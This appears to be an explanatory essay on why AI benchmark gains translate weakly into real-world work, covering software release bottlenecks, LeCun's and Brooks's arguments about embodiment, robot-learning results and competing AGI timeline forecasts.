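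Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to weak links, mainly human ones. Somebody has to decide what to build, review the changes and take responsibility for the release, and AI speeds up these steps less. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If writing code takes a fraction s of the time needed for a release, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same:

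increase in releases = 1 / (1 − s + s/2.8) − 1

With s at 36%, the increase is about 30%, which matches the study. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only about 56%. This calculation simplifies the real process, in which people can review one change while an agent writes another.

Slow human review may not be the only reason the gain shrinks between commits and releases. If agents write code that needs more checking, part of the delay in review comes from a weakness in the models. Developers may also save their work more often when they use an agent, so 180% more commits may mean less than 180% more useful code. The study shows where the gain shrinks much more clearly than why. MIT Sloan reports that developers who used the tools still released 30% more, which is a substantial gain for a company that sells software if people want the extra releases.

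### Explaining the weak results

A model with excellent test scores may do less well outside the test for several reasons. It may lack a skill that the test didn't measure. It may have the skill but lack context, such as a customer's history, or fail to retain information from an hour earlier. The study may have used a model that is now out of date. People elsewhere in the process may be slowing the work down, or may not have started using the model. These explanations lead to different expectations, because a better model would fix only some of the problems.

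| Study | Explanations that the design makes unlikely | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | Slow adoption, slow colleagues | Competence, missing context, old models |
| Office shop, first phase | Slow adoption | Competence, missing context, old model |
| Biology trial | Slow adoption | Competence, old models, beginners who ask the wrong questions |
| Research questions | Slow adoption, slow colleagues | Competence, missing context, the graders' preferences |
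| Software releases | Slow adoption | Human bottlenecks, code that needs more checking |

Slow adoption doesn't explain any of these results, because everyone involved was already using the models. It could still explain much of why the economy has changed so little, which was Yao's question, but these studies don't measure it.

The age of the models matters most for the biology trial, the freelance projects and the first phase of the shop, which all used systems from 2025. METR's time horizons grew severalfold in the following year, though mostly on software tasks. Age doesn't explain the research result well, because it came from models that were among the best available in mid-2026. Anyone who relied on the Metaculus forecasting scores from the spring of 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind, would have been badly wrong a year later.

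No single study separates all the explanations. The research evaluation comes closest to isolating competence, because it removed the need for human help and provided plenty of time and computing, but it can't distinguish poor judgement from missing background. Repeating it after giving the agents the authors' notes and failed experiments would help separate the two. The software study is the best evidence for human bottlenecks, because it follows the same kind of work from the first change to the release.

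To identify a cause properly, researchers have to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Only Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this, when they slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, and they were explaining a success. Anthropic changed the shop's model and its software in the same period, so nobody can tell which change stopped the losses. To find out, Anthropic could run one shop with the old model and the new software, and another with the new model and the old software, and compare the accounts.

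## Language, bodies and the physical world, 1988 to 2026

Claude could order soft drinks for Anthropic's shop, but people had to put them in the fridge. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this kind of gap in 1988, when he wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Sight and movement feel effortless because our ancestors evolved them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels hard.

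*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) built a research programme on the same idea. Vertebrates appeared about three billion years after the first single cells, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded from this that language and expert reasoning are "rather simple" once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings. The time evolution took is an unreliable measure of difficulty, since fish were under no selection pressure to develop language. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention because progress sped up after they appeared. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built around sensing.

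Herbert, one of the robots Brooks's group built, wandered into offices and took empty drink cans. It had no map of the office, and its parts didn't exchange messages. One part drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm. The arm started moving when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would take it. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", so Herbert looked again instead of relying on a complete list of facts, as SHRDLU had needed for its table.

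Moravec and Brooks both give a reason to expect machines to master symbols before they master the physical world. In chess, people have already reduced the scene to pieces and squares, so the machine can skip perception, which took longest to evolve. AI has progressed in that order. In 2025, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no robot could reliably clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar home.

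Brooks's stronger claim was that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and motors. "Typed input and output are no longer of interest," he wrote. That judgment now looks mistaken, because systems with typed input and output have gone much further than his robots did. Brooks later founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. In a recent post quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he wrote that embodied AI is "having its moment in the sun".

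### The present case against language alone

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a large stake in this argument. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which are meant to predict what an AI's actions will lead to. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says language systems fool us because they handle language well, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He adds that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

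AI can model some worlds made of text. Small networks trained on game moves can keep track of a board, and GPT-5 often predicted exactly what an action would do in a simulated household. But those predictions were sentences, and a model can correctly predict that a drawer will open without being able to work out how hard to pull it.

LeCun's favourite examples are more physical. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher at the first attempt. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, but only within set areas, and developing them took millions of miles of driving. So the driving example is better evidence that machines learn slowly than that they can't learn.

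The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in *From Words to Worlds*, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". In a passage quoted in UVA School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*, she wrote that even leading models that accept images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics. Her claim applies to the models of that time, and results of this kind have often become outdated within a year.

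Li also draws on historical examples. James Hargreaves saw that one worker could spin several threads at once if the spindles stood side by side, and Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by handling metal and wire models. The Decoder quotes Li as saying that text alone can capture none of this. The examples show how people made these discoveries, but not that a machine has to make them in the same way. Text also captured the result of Watson and Crick's work quite well, since they announced the structure in a paper of about a page.

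### How much does a four-year-old see?

LeCun's best-known argument compares a child's visual experience with a language model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about 100 trillion bytes. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at roughly the same amount, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. When he spoke to Fridman in 2024, he used 20 megabytes a second for the eyes and a smaller figure for the text, which made the child's total about 50 times larger. Since then, the estimate for the eyes has fallen tenfold and the estimate for text has risen fivefold, so the two totals are now about equal.

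Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may be worth much more than a byte of vision. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, provide a way to test this. They estimate that one optic nerve can carry at most about 100 megabits a second, so two eyes could send up to about 25 megabytes a second, enough for either of LeCun's figures. But they also find that people act on only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, memorising cards or solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to 72 megabytes. English contains about one bit of information per character, so 10¹⁴ characters of text would hold about 12.5 million megabytes.

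*Will we run out of data?* (2022), which estimates how much training data is left, uses a different conversion rate. It assumes that an image is equivalent to about 30 tokens of text and a second of video is equivalent to one image. The table applies each measure to the same four years.

| Measure | Child's vision | Text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes, LeCun in 2024 | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Vision, by about 58 times |
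| Raw bytes, LeCun in 2026 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | About equal |
| 30 tokens for each second of video | 1.7 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Text, by about 5,800 times |
| Information a person can act on | 72 megabytes | 12.5 million megabytes | Text, by about 170,000 times |

The answer changes by a factor of ten million depending on the unit, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side. The last row understates what the child learns, because children surely learn things from seeing that a typing test doesn't measure. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds little. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes, which adapted to a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that calculation covers one simple statistic. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to know how milk pours, but it must be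 more than a few.

LeCun also has a good answer to the complaint that most of what the eyes send is redundant. A system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, because it can only predict one part of a scene from another if the two are related. Such a system can't learn anything from pure noise, even though noise has a lot of information per byte, because its parts are unrelated.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes networks that learned to match words to things in video from cameras worn by children. Extra data helped far more when the network's image-processing part had learned from large amounts of internet data than when it had learned from the children's own video. Children learn words from their own view of the world, so they must have something that the recording lacks, which could be abilities they are born with or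 a better way of learning.

Another possible explanation is that children act on the world. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds who systematically throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall, and who are fascinated when a helium balloon doesn't. A network trained on footage of this can't choose what to drop next. This is a stronger argument for bodies than the count of bytes. It resembles the taxi-route result, in which the network trained only on sensible journeys failed when it had to take a detour.

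Text does seem able to make up for missing images in learning what words mean, though. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that networks learned some aspects of word meaning more efficiently with images than from text alone, but that with a reasonably large amount of text, networks without images did as well or better. This fits Sutskever's idea of an exchange rate between words and images.

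### People who lose language, and people who never saw

LeCun told Fridman that imagining a water bottle rotated 90 degrees has nothing to do with language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews evidence from neuroscience that supports him. Some people whose strokes have destroyed most of their ability to produce or understand sentences can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what caused what. In one study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men could not reliably tell a sentence in which a man kills a lion from one in which the lion kills the man, yet could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters. In brain scans of healthy people, the regions that respond to sentences show little activity during sums and logic puzzles.

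These patients had used language for decades before their strokes, so it may have helped build the abilities that survived. Even if it didn't, the finding shows only that human brains can reason without language. We can't infer from this that a network trained on language won't reason. Such a network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which is no more like speech than the activity of a brain region is. Fedorenko and her co-authors also discuss the reverse cases, people who speak fluently but reason poorly. These cases matter more for judging language models because they show that even in people, fluency is an unreliable sign of reasoning ability.

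People on the other side of the argument often mention Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a successful author. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* applies the point to LeCun's numbers, saying that anyone who compares a child's sensory data with a model's training text should put blind and deafblind people on the same chart. A person blind from birth misses nearly all of LeCun's 100 trillion bytes and still grows up to understand the world, so human intelligence can't depend on those bytes.

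But Keller also had touch, smell and a body. In her own account, she grasped what words were when her teacher held one of her hands under running water and spelled "water" into the other. Her account is a very good illustration of the link between words and things that Bender and Koller describe.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what blind people know about how animals look in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about the animals' shape, size and texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people find colour the easiest of these to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had simply remembered descriptions. The researchers think the blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A model trained on text could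 make some of the same inferences.

These cases show that people can understand the world without sight, and that language and inference can make up for much of what is missing. But no one has grown up with language and no senses, so there is no human example of learning from text alone. LeCun's requirement is looser than it sounds. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some environment, which could be simulated.

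### Learning from video

A language model can list a probability for every possible next token, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, because there are too many. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Some details also can't be predicted from earlier frames. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room, where the earlier frames don't reveal the texture of the carpet. A system that has to guess every pixel tends to produce a blurry average of the possible frames.

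His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene and leaves out details that nobody could predict. It works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of a clip into a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder does the same for the whole clip.
3. A predictor uses the first list to guess the second.
4. A training program adjusts the networks to shrink the difference.

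The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder(whole clip) |

If the encoders produce the same numbers for every clip, the loss is zero even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. One common protection is to make the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so that the two can't quickly converge on the same output for every clip.

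Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints the summary of Meta's V-JEPA 2 paper (2025), the most developed test of this idea for robots. The researchers trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, so that it could predict the results of a movement. To plan, the system is given a photograph of the desired result and uses the model to predict the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, makes the first movement, then plans again from a new camera image. Deep Blue also chose moves by looking ahead, but it used rules its engineers had written by hand, while V-JEPA 2 learned its rules mostly from watching video.

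The researchers ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, and Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80% of the time. The system is a world model in the full sense, learned with no text, and is the best evidence for the constructive half of LeCun's case. The tasks were very simple, though, each involving an object on a table and a picture of where it should go. The system was also the best of its time at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, scoring 39.7% when allowed five guesses.

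Google DeepMind took the opposite approach with Genie 3 (2025), which generates every frame. A user describes a scene in words and can then walk around in it at 24 frames a second, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. LeCun had told Fridman that years of work on predicting video pixels had been "a complete failure", but Genie 3 makes that hard to defend as a general rule. To be useful to a robot, however, a simulated glass must tip at the right angle as well as look convincing, because search tends to exploit any error in a simulator.

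### From an instruction to a motor command

The other route starts with a network that already handles text and images, and teaches it to move a robot. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is the easiest to follow. Suppose someone asks it to pick up an apple:

1. A camera takes a picture, and an encoder turns patches of it into lists of numbers in the same form that the network uses for words.
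2. The program adds the instruction as ordinary text tokens.
3. The network reads both and produces tokens, one after another, as if it were answering a question.
4. These tokens stand for eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to stop, three say how far to move the hand in each direction, three say how to rotate it, and one sets the gripper.
5. A program converts each number into a physical quantity, and the arm's own controller works out how to drive the motors.
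6. The camera takes another picture and everything repeats, between one and three times a second for the largest version.

Each number runs from 0 to 255 and marks one of 256 equal slices of the range allowed. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in a single step, the number k means:

movement = −10 + 20 × (k + 0.5) / 256 centimetres

So 192 means about 5 centimetres forward. To train the network, people steer robots by remote control through many tasks while a program records the picture, the instruction and the movement at each moment. The training loss is the same prediction loss as for text, with movements in place of words, so a robot controller of this kind is literally a next-token predictor.

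One or three decisions a second is too slow for folding a shirt, so a later system, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence (2025), produces a second of movement at a time, in 50 small steps. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion instead of using the 256 slices. Before each stretch of movement it writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", which helps it break a job like cleaning a kitchen into parts.

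### What the words contributed

Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in more than 6,000 trials. In situations absent from the robot data, such as new objects and backgrounds, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier controller without the same training on web text and images. RT-2 also handled requests that nobody had demonstrated to a robot. It chose a toy dinosaur when asked to pick up the extinct animal, and a rock when it had to find something to use as a hammer.

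RT-2 was a much larger network than RT-1, so this comparison alone doesn't show that text made the difference. The researchers also trained a version of RT-2 on the robot data alone, starting from random numbers. It succeeded less than 10% of the time in unfamiliar situations, while a network of the same size that had first learned from the web succeeded over 40%. Skill did transfer in this case, because knowledge from web pages and pictures changed what a physical arm did.

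RT-2's developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web. It could apply its existing movements to a toy dinosaur it had never handled, but it could not wipe a table unless someone had demonstrated wiping, however many descriptions of wiping its training data contained. In 2024 LeCun called attaching vision to a language model "basically hacks", since such systems don't learn intuitive physics. RT-2 suggests that this approach works well for choosing what to pick up but does little to improve how the robot moves.

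### Robots in unfamiliar homes

RT-2's trials took place mostly in office kitchens like the ones where its data came from, and homes vary more. In *OK-Robot* (2024), Peiqi Liu and colleagues combined ready-made models that find an object from its name with others that navigate and grasp, and tested a robot in ten homes without training it on any of them. The robot moved the requested object to the right place 58.5% of the time, and 82% of the time in tidier rooms. Its failures were split fairly evenly among finding the wrong object, choosing an unworkable grip and hardware trouble.

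*Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru and colleagues, 2024) separates the contributions of movement data and language models more clearly. Its controllers learned five jobs, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags, from about a thousand demonstrations each, and used no language. In new places with new objects, they succeeded about 74% of the time. A language model then checked pictures of the result and had the robot try again if the job wasn't done. This raised the success rate to 90%, so most of the success came from the new movement data.

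In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on longer jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed, in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with much more from other robots and the web. Performance in new homes rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms. When the developers left out the web data, the overall results on household jobs hardly changed, but the robot became worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of object. As in RT-2, the words in the web data helped the robot identify things, and the demonstrations supplied the movements.

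The company ran these tests itself. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a related controller, π0, in more than 300 trials in their own laboratory. Without further training, it completed simple tasks roughly 20 to 50% of the time, and it sometimes froze partway through. Anyone choosing a robot should probably expect results closer to Pennsylvania's than to the company's, because the Pennsylvania group did not build the system and chose its own objects and instructions.

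| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, mostly in office kitchens | 62% |
| OK-Robot | Ten homes | 58.5% |
| Robot Utility Models | New places and objects, five jobs | 74%, or 90% with a language model checking |
| V-JEPA 2 | Two new laboratories, moving one object | 65 to 80% |
| π0, tested independently | New laboratory, simple tasks | roughly 20 to 50% |

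The tasks differ too much to rank the systems, but none of these success rates is high enough for housework. If clearing a table takes 20 actions and the robot can't notice and fix its mistakes, a 95% success rate per action means the whole job goes right only 36% of the time. At 99% per action, that rises to 82%. Physical Intelligence worked on this problem in a later system, π*0.6 (2025), which practised on the job and learned from its failures and from people's corrections. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. The idea is the same as training on checkable rewards, except that each attempt takes minutes and can cause a spill.

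On the whole, the household results are method transfer. Prediction from large amounts of data worked again, but with new data about movement, and the models learned the names and uses of things from text. The results also suggest that Moravec's explanation needs revising. He thought that reasoning takes little computation and movement an enormous amount, yet π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Robots mainly lack experience, because hardly anyone had recorded the forces and joint angles involved in loading a dishwasher, whereas people had filled the internet with text before anyone trained a model on it.

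If the shortage of data is the main obstacle, robots should keep improving as companies collect more. Simulation could make that data cheaper to collect. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses why Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, bought the robotics company SceniX in July 2026, and how robots might train in simulated copies of real places. The rules of chess were enough to simulate the game for AlphaZero, but simulating a kitchen also requires someone to measure physical properties such as the friction of a wet plate.

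## What the argument implies for forecasts, and how forecasts have fared

If robots mainly lack recorded experience, companies can collect more, and the weakness only causes a delay. If they lack something that more data can't supply, the wait could be of any length. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, face the same question about language models. In December 2023, Patel expected AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner if larger models kept becoming better and more general, and a much longer wait if they didn't.

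### From a time horizon to a date

METR's time horizons make it possible to put numbers on this choice. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Suppose someone wants to know when a model's horizon will reach a month of work, or 167 hours:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 16 hours to 167 requires about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, that would take about 14 months, until spring 2027.

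However, nearly all of METR's tasks have a score, unlike most of a month's office work. To get a date for unscored work, a forecaster has to assume how well ability carries over from scored tasks. The forecaster could assume a lag, with models starting at a horizon a tenth as long on unscored work, or 1.6 hours. Another option is to assume a slower rate, with that horizon doubling every 12 months instead of every four. The tenth and the 12 months are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

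| Starting horizon on unscored work | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 14 months (spring 2027) | 41 months (summer 2029) |
| 1.6 hours | 27 months (mid-2028) | 80 months (late 2032) |

At the faster rate, a tenfold gap in level adds only 13 months, and a hundredfold gap adds 27. Tripling the doubling time triples the whole wait, including the time needed to close any gap in level. So two people can agree about everything today's models do badly and still make forecasts that differ by years, if only one of them thinks these weaknesses are shrinking as fast as test scores are rising.

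Requiring more reliability has the same effect as a gap in level. Under METR's formula with β set to 1, a model that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time at four-hour tasks and 99% of the time at tasks of about ten minutes. Getting a month of work done with 80% reliability therefore takes two more doublings, or eight months, than for 50%. For 99%, the extra wait is about 27 months.

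In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR estimated time horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Most of the horizons doubled every two to six months, while the horizon for self-driving doubled less than once a year. AI therefore seems to be behind on computer use but improving there at a similar pace, whereas its progress in driving seems slower. But all these tasks have scores, so the comparison is little evidence about work that nobody can score.

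The assumptions could be tested well before 2032. If models only have a tenfold lag on unscored work, they should be able to do a two-day unscored job half the time by spring 2027. If they also improve at the slower rate on such work, they shouldn't reach that point until summer 2029. Expert judges could check this with real projects, as they did in the freelance study.

### AlphaStar and the speed of learning

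In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Three weeks later, Bouchard put the chance by the end of 2034 at under 1 in 5,000. Bouchard thinks general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, so even a huge collection of slowly learned skills would not qualify.

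The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. The game is much closer to war than chess is, because each player sees only part of the map and both act at once. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Bouchard puts this practice at 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

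The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an earlier version of the system, in which each agent had up to 200 years of practice. That version beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the world's strongest StarCraft II professionals, 5–0, although it played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and did not have to move a camera to see its units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version, for which 12 agents each played 16,000 matches at once for 44 days. Together they played about 23,000 years' worth of matches at normal speed.

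| What one counts | Years of play | Multiple of 23 human years |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, one agent | up to 200 | up to 9 |
| Final version, one agent at normal speed | about 1,900 | about 80 |
| Final version, all 12 agents at normal speed | about 23,000 | about 1,000 |
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | about 2,600 |

Bouchard's total would be right if the games ran about two and a half times faster than normal. The larger totals are defensible because counting a single agent leaves out the learning its opponents needed to be useful to train against. The 23-year figure is also a deliberate overestimate. People learn StarCraft much faster than the agent by any of these counts, so the table weakens only the precise figure.

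It is much less clear whether the ratio applies to other systems. *SCC* describes a later StarCraft program that beat top professionals with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. More importantly, AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while a human beginner already knows what an army is and why one might scout. Like the human, a language model starts a new task with a lot of earlier learning. GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples, and GPT-6 Astra did well on games that came without instructions. A fairer comparison would count how many attempts a trained model needs to learn a new task. Bouchard could reply, correctly, that a model usually keeps nothing from those attempts once they leave its context, which is a serious handicap in a job.

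Bouchard also argues that AI skills are frozen while the world keeps changing. A few weeks before the AlphaStar tests, for example, the game's publisher changed the set of maps. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the program but had it play only on the four old maps that remained among the seven available. Playing under anonymous accounts, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but the researchers acknowledge that these conditions did not measure how it would cope with people who played it repeatedly. Bouchard thinks a professional would lose a five-game match in one sitting but win a 100-game match over a month. The evidence for this is anecdotal, though the weaknesses found in KataGo make it plausible.

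By 2026, developers were replacing frozen models with new ones every few months. That may be often enough to keep up with changes in tax law or programming tools, but it's too slow to stop a customer who finds a trick one day from using it again the next, as the staff did with Claude's shop.

### The claim that no model had produced a new idea

Bouchard gives other reasons why scaling won't be enough. There is hardly any data for many skills, such as psychotherapy, where privacy keeps sessions from being recorded. Bouchard also points to a physical limit, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can repeat that particular increase. But nobody knows how much computation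 AGI needs, and developers can look for methods that need less of it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026 without anything like a million new data centres.

The argument's most easily tested claim is that language models had produced trillions of tokens without coming up with one correct and novel idea in any academic or technical field. Bouchard doubted that a million times more data and computation would change this. The claim was already questionable in November 2025, because Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve that May. In this system, Gemini models propose programs and other software scores them. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. A sceptic could credit the search and the scoring rather than the language models.

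That reply is much harder to make about the Riemann hypothesis. About a year after Bouchard's post, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, and it contains much that no model could have copied. Bouchard's claim is now false as a general statement about language models, but it may still hold in fields without a proof checker. Bouchard named physics, biology, economics and philosophy, and the agents that tried two open questions in machine learning made no substantial progress on either.

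Bouchard assumed that having new ideas requires the quick, flexible learning that current systems lack. Hofstadter made a similar mistake when he supposed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. The proof doesn't show that Claude learns quickly, so it doesn't refute Bouchard's main thesis. But it does show that a system can do more without quick learning than Bouchard thought.

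Bouchard's upper limit of 0.1% leaves almost no room for a mistake in the argument. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, the probability of AGI by 2032 is at least 0.5%, five times that limit. One of the five supporting reasons failed in mathematics within about a year, so a 5% chance of error seems low.

### What other forecasters assume about transfer

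In the comments on the post, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute objected that the institute's expert panel gave a median chance of 23% to a "rapid scenario" by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can make a hot drink and fix the plumbing in any home. The employee's own estimate was 2 or 3%, with a guess that AGI was 25 years away, but the employee still found Bouchard's confidence extreme.

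Bouchard answered that language models were "just another narrow AI", like AlphaGo, and that nobody should have changed a forecast because of them. The employee replied that the techniques seemed more general than the systems, since similar methods had worked on images, language, code, Go and proteins. Bouchard was denying skill transfer and the employee was pointing to method transfer, so both can be right about the past. But a forecaster has to judge whether the method will keep working on tasks that have no score.

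Other forecasters give different answers, and they often forecast different events. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's horizon.

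The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Together, the experts' figures suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

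LeCun gives no date for language models to reach human-level intelligence because he doesn't expect them to. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path" to it. In October 2024 he wrote that AI would take "several years if not a decade" to reach human level, so he is not especially pessimistic about AI in general. Ord's forecast is about the pace of progress. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work quotes him as expecting "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

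| Forecast | Event | Date | Premise about transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI becomes more valuable to an AI company than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (median) | Gains on scored software tasks soon carry over to real projects |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Some occupations lag far behind scored tasks or improve more slowly |
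| LeCun, September 2026 | Language models reach human-level intelligence | Never | Skill with text does not turn into an understanding of the physical world |
| Ord, 2026 | Progress slows appreciably | 2027 onwards | None, since the forecast rests on the cost of computation |
| Bouchard, November 2025 | AGI that learns quickly from little data | Under 0.02% by the end of 2034 | Neither today's skills nor today's methods cope with new situations |

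Individual experts on the panel may have other reasons for forecasting a late date, such as an expected shortage of money or chips. The premise in the table is only the simplest one that fits such a forecast.

The forecasts for 2028 and 2050 could both come true. AI might take over the programming at an AI company and still be worse than a good divorce lawyer at the job for another twenty years. The AI Futures Project thinks this is unlikely, because it expects automated programmers to speed up AI research, which would bring the other abilities sooner. That requires AI to choose the right experiments as well as write code, and the agents in the NeurIPS test did all the engineering but failed to choose the right experiments.

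Ord's forecast affects every date that relies on a steady trend. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, the 27-month wait in the worked example would become 54 months, even if skills transferred just as well.

Sceptics often cite surveys of experts instead of giving a dated forecast. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* cites one in which 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would lead to AGI. But someone who calls an outcome unlikely might still give it a 10% chance, which is a hundred times Bouchard's figure. The survey also asked only about scaling, and an expert who doubts that scaling will lead to AGI may, like LeCun, expect another method to work within a decade.

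### Tests passed early, work changed late

Panels of forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to take longer to pass tests than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. These forecasters knew about the trend and had good reason to be careful, so sceptics can't attribute the errors to ignorance.

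Predictions about work have tended to fail in the other direction, by expecting too much too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. So fourteen months after the forecast, even a company with early access to its own models had not clearly reached 90%. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That October even the best agent in the freelance study did acceptable work on very few projects.

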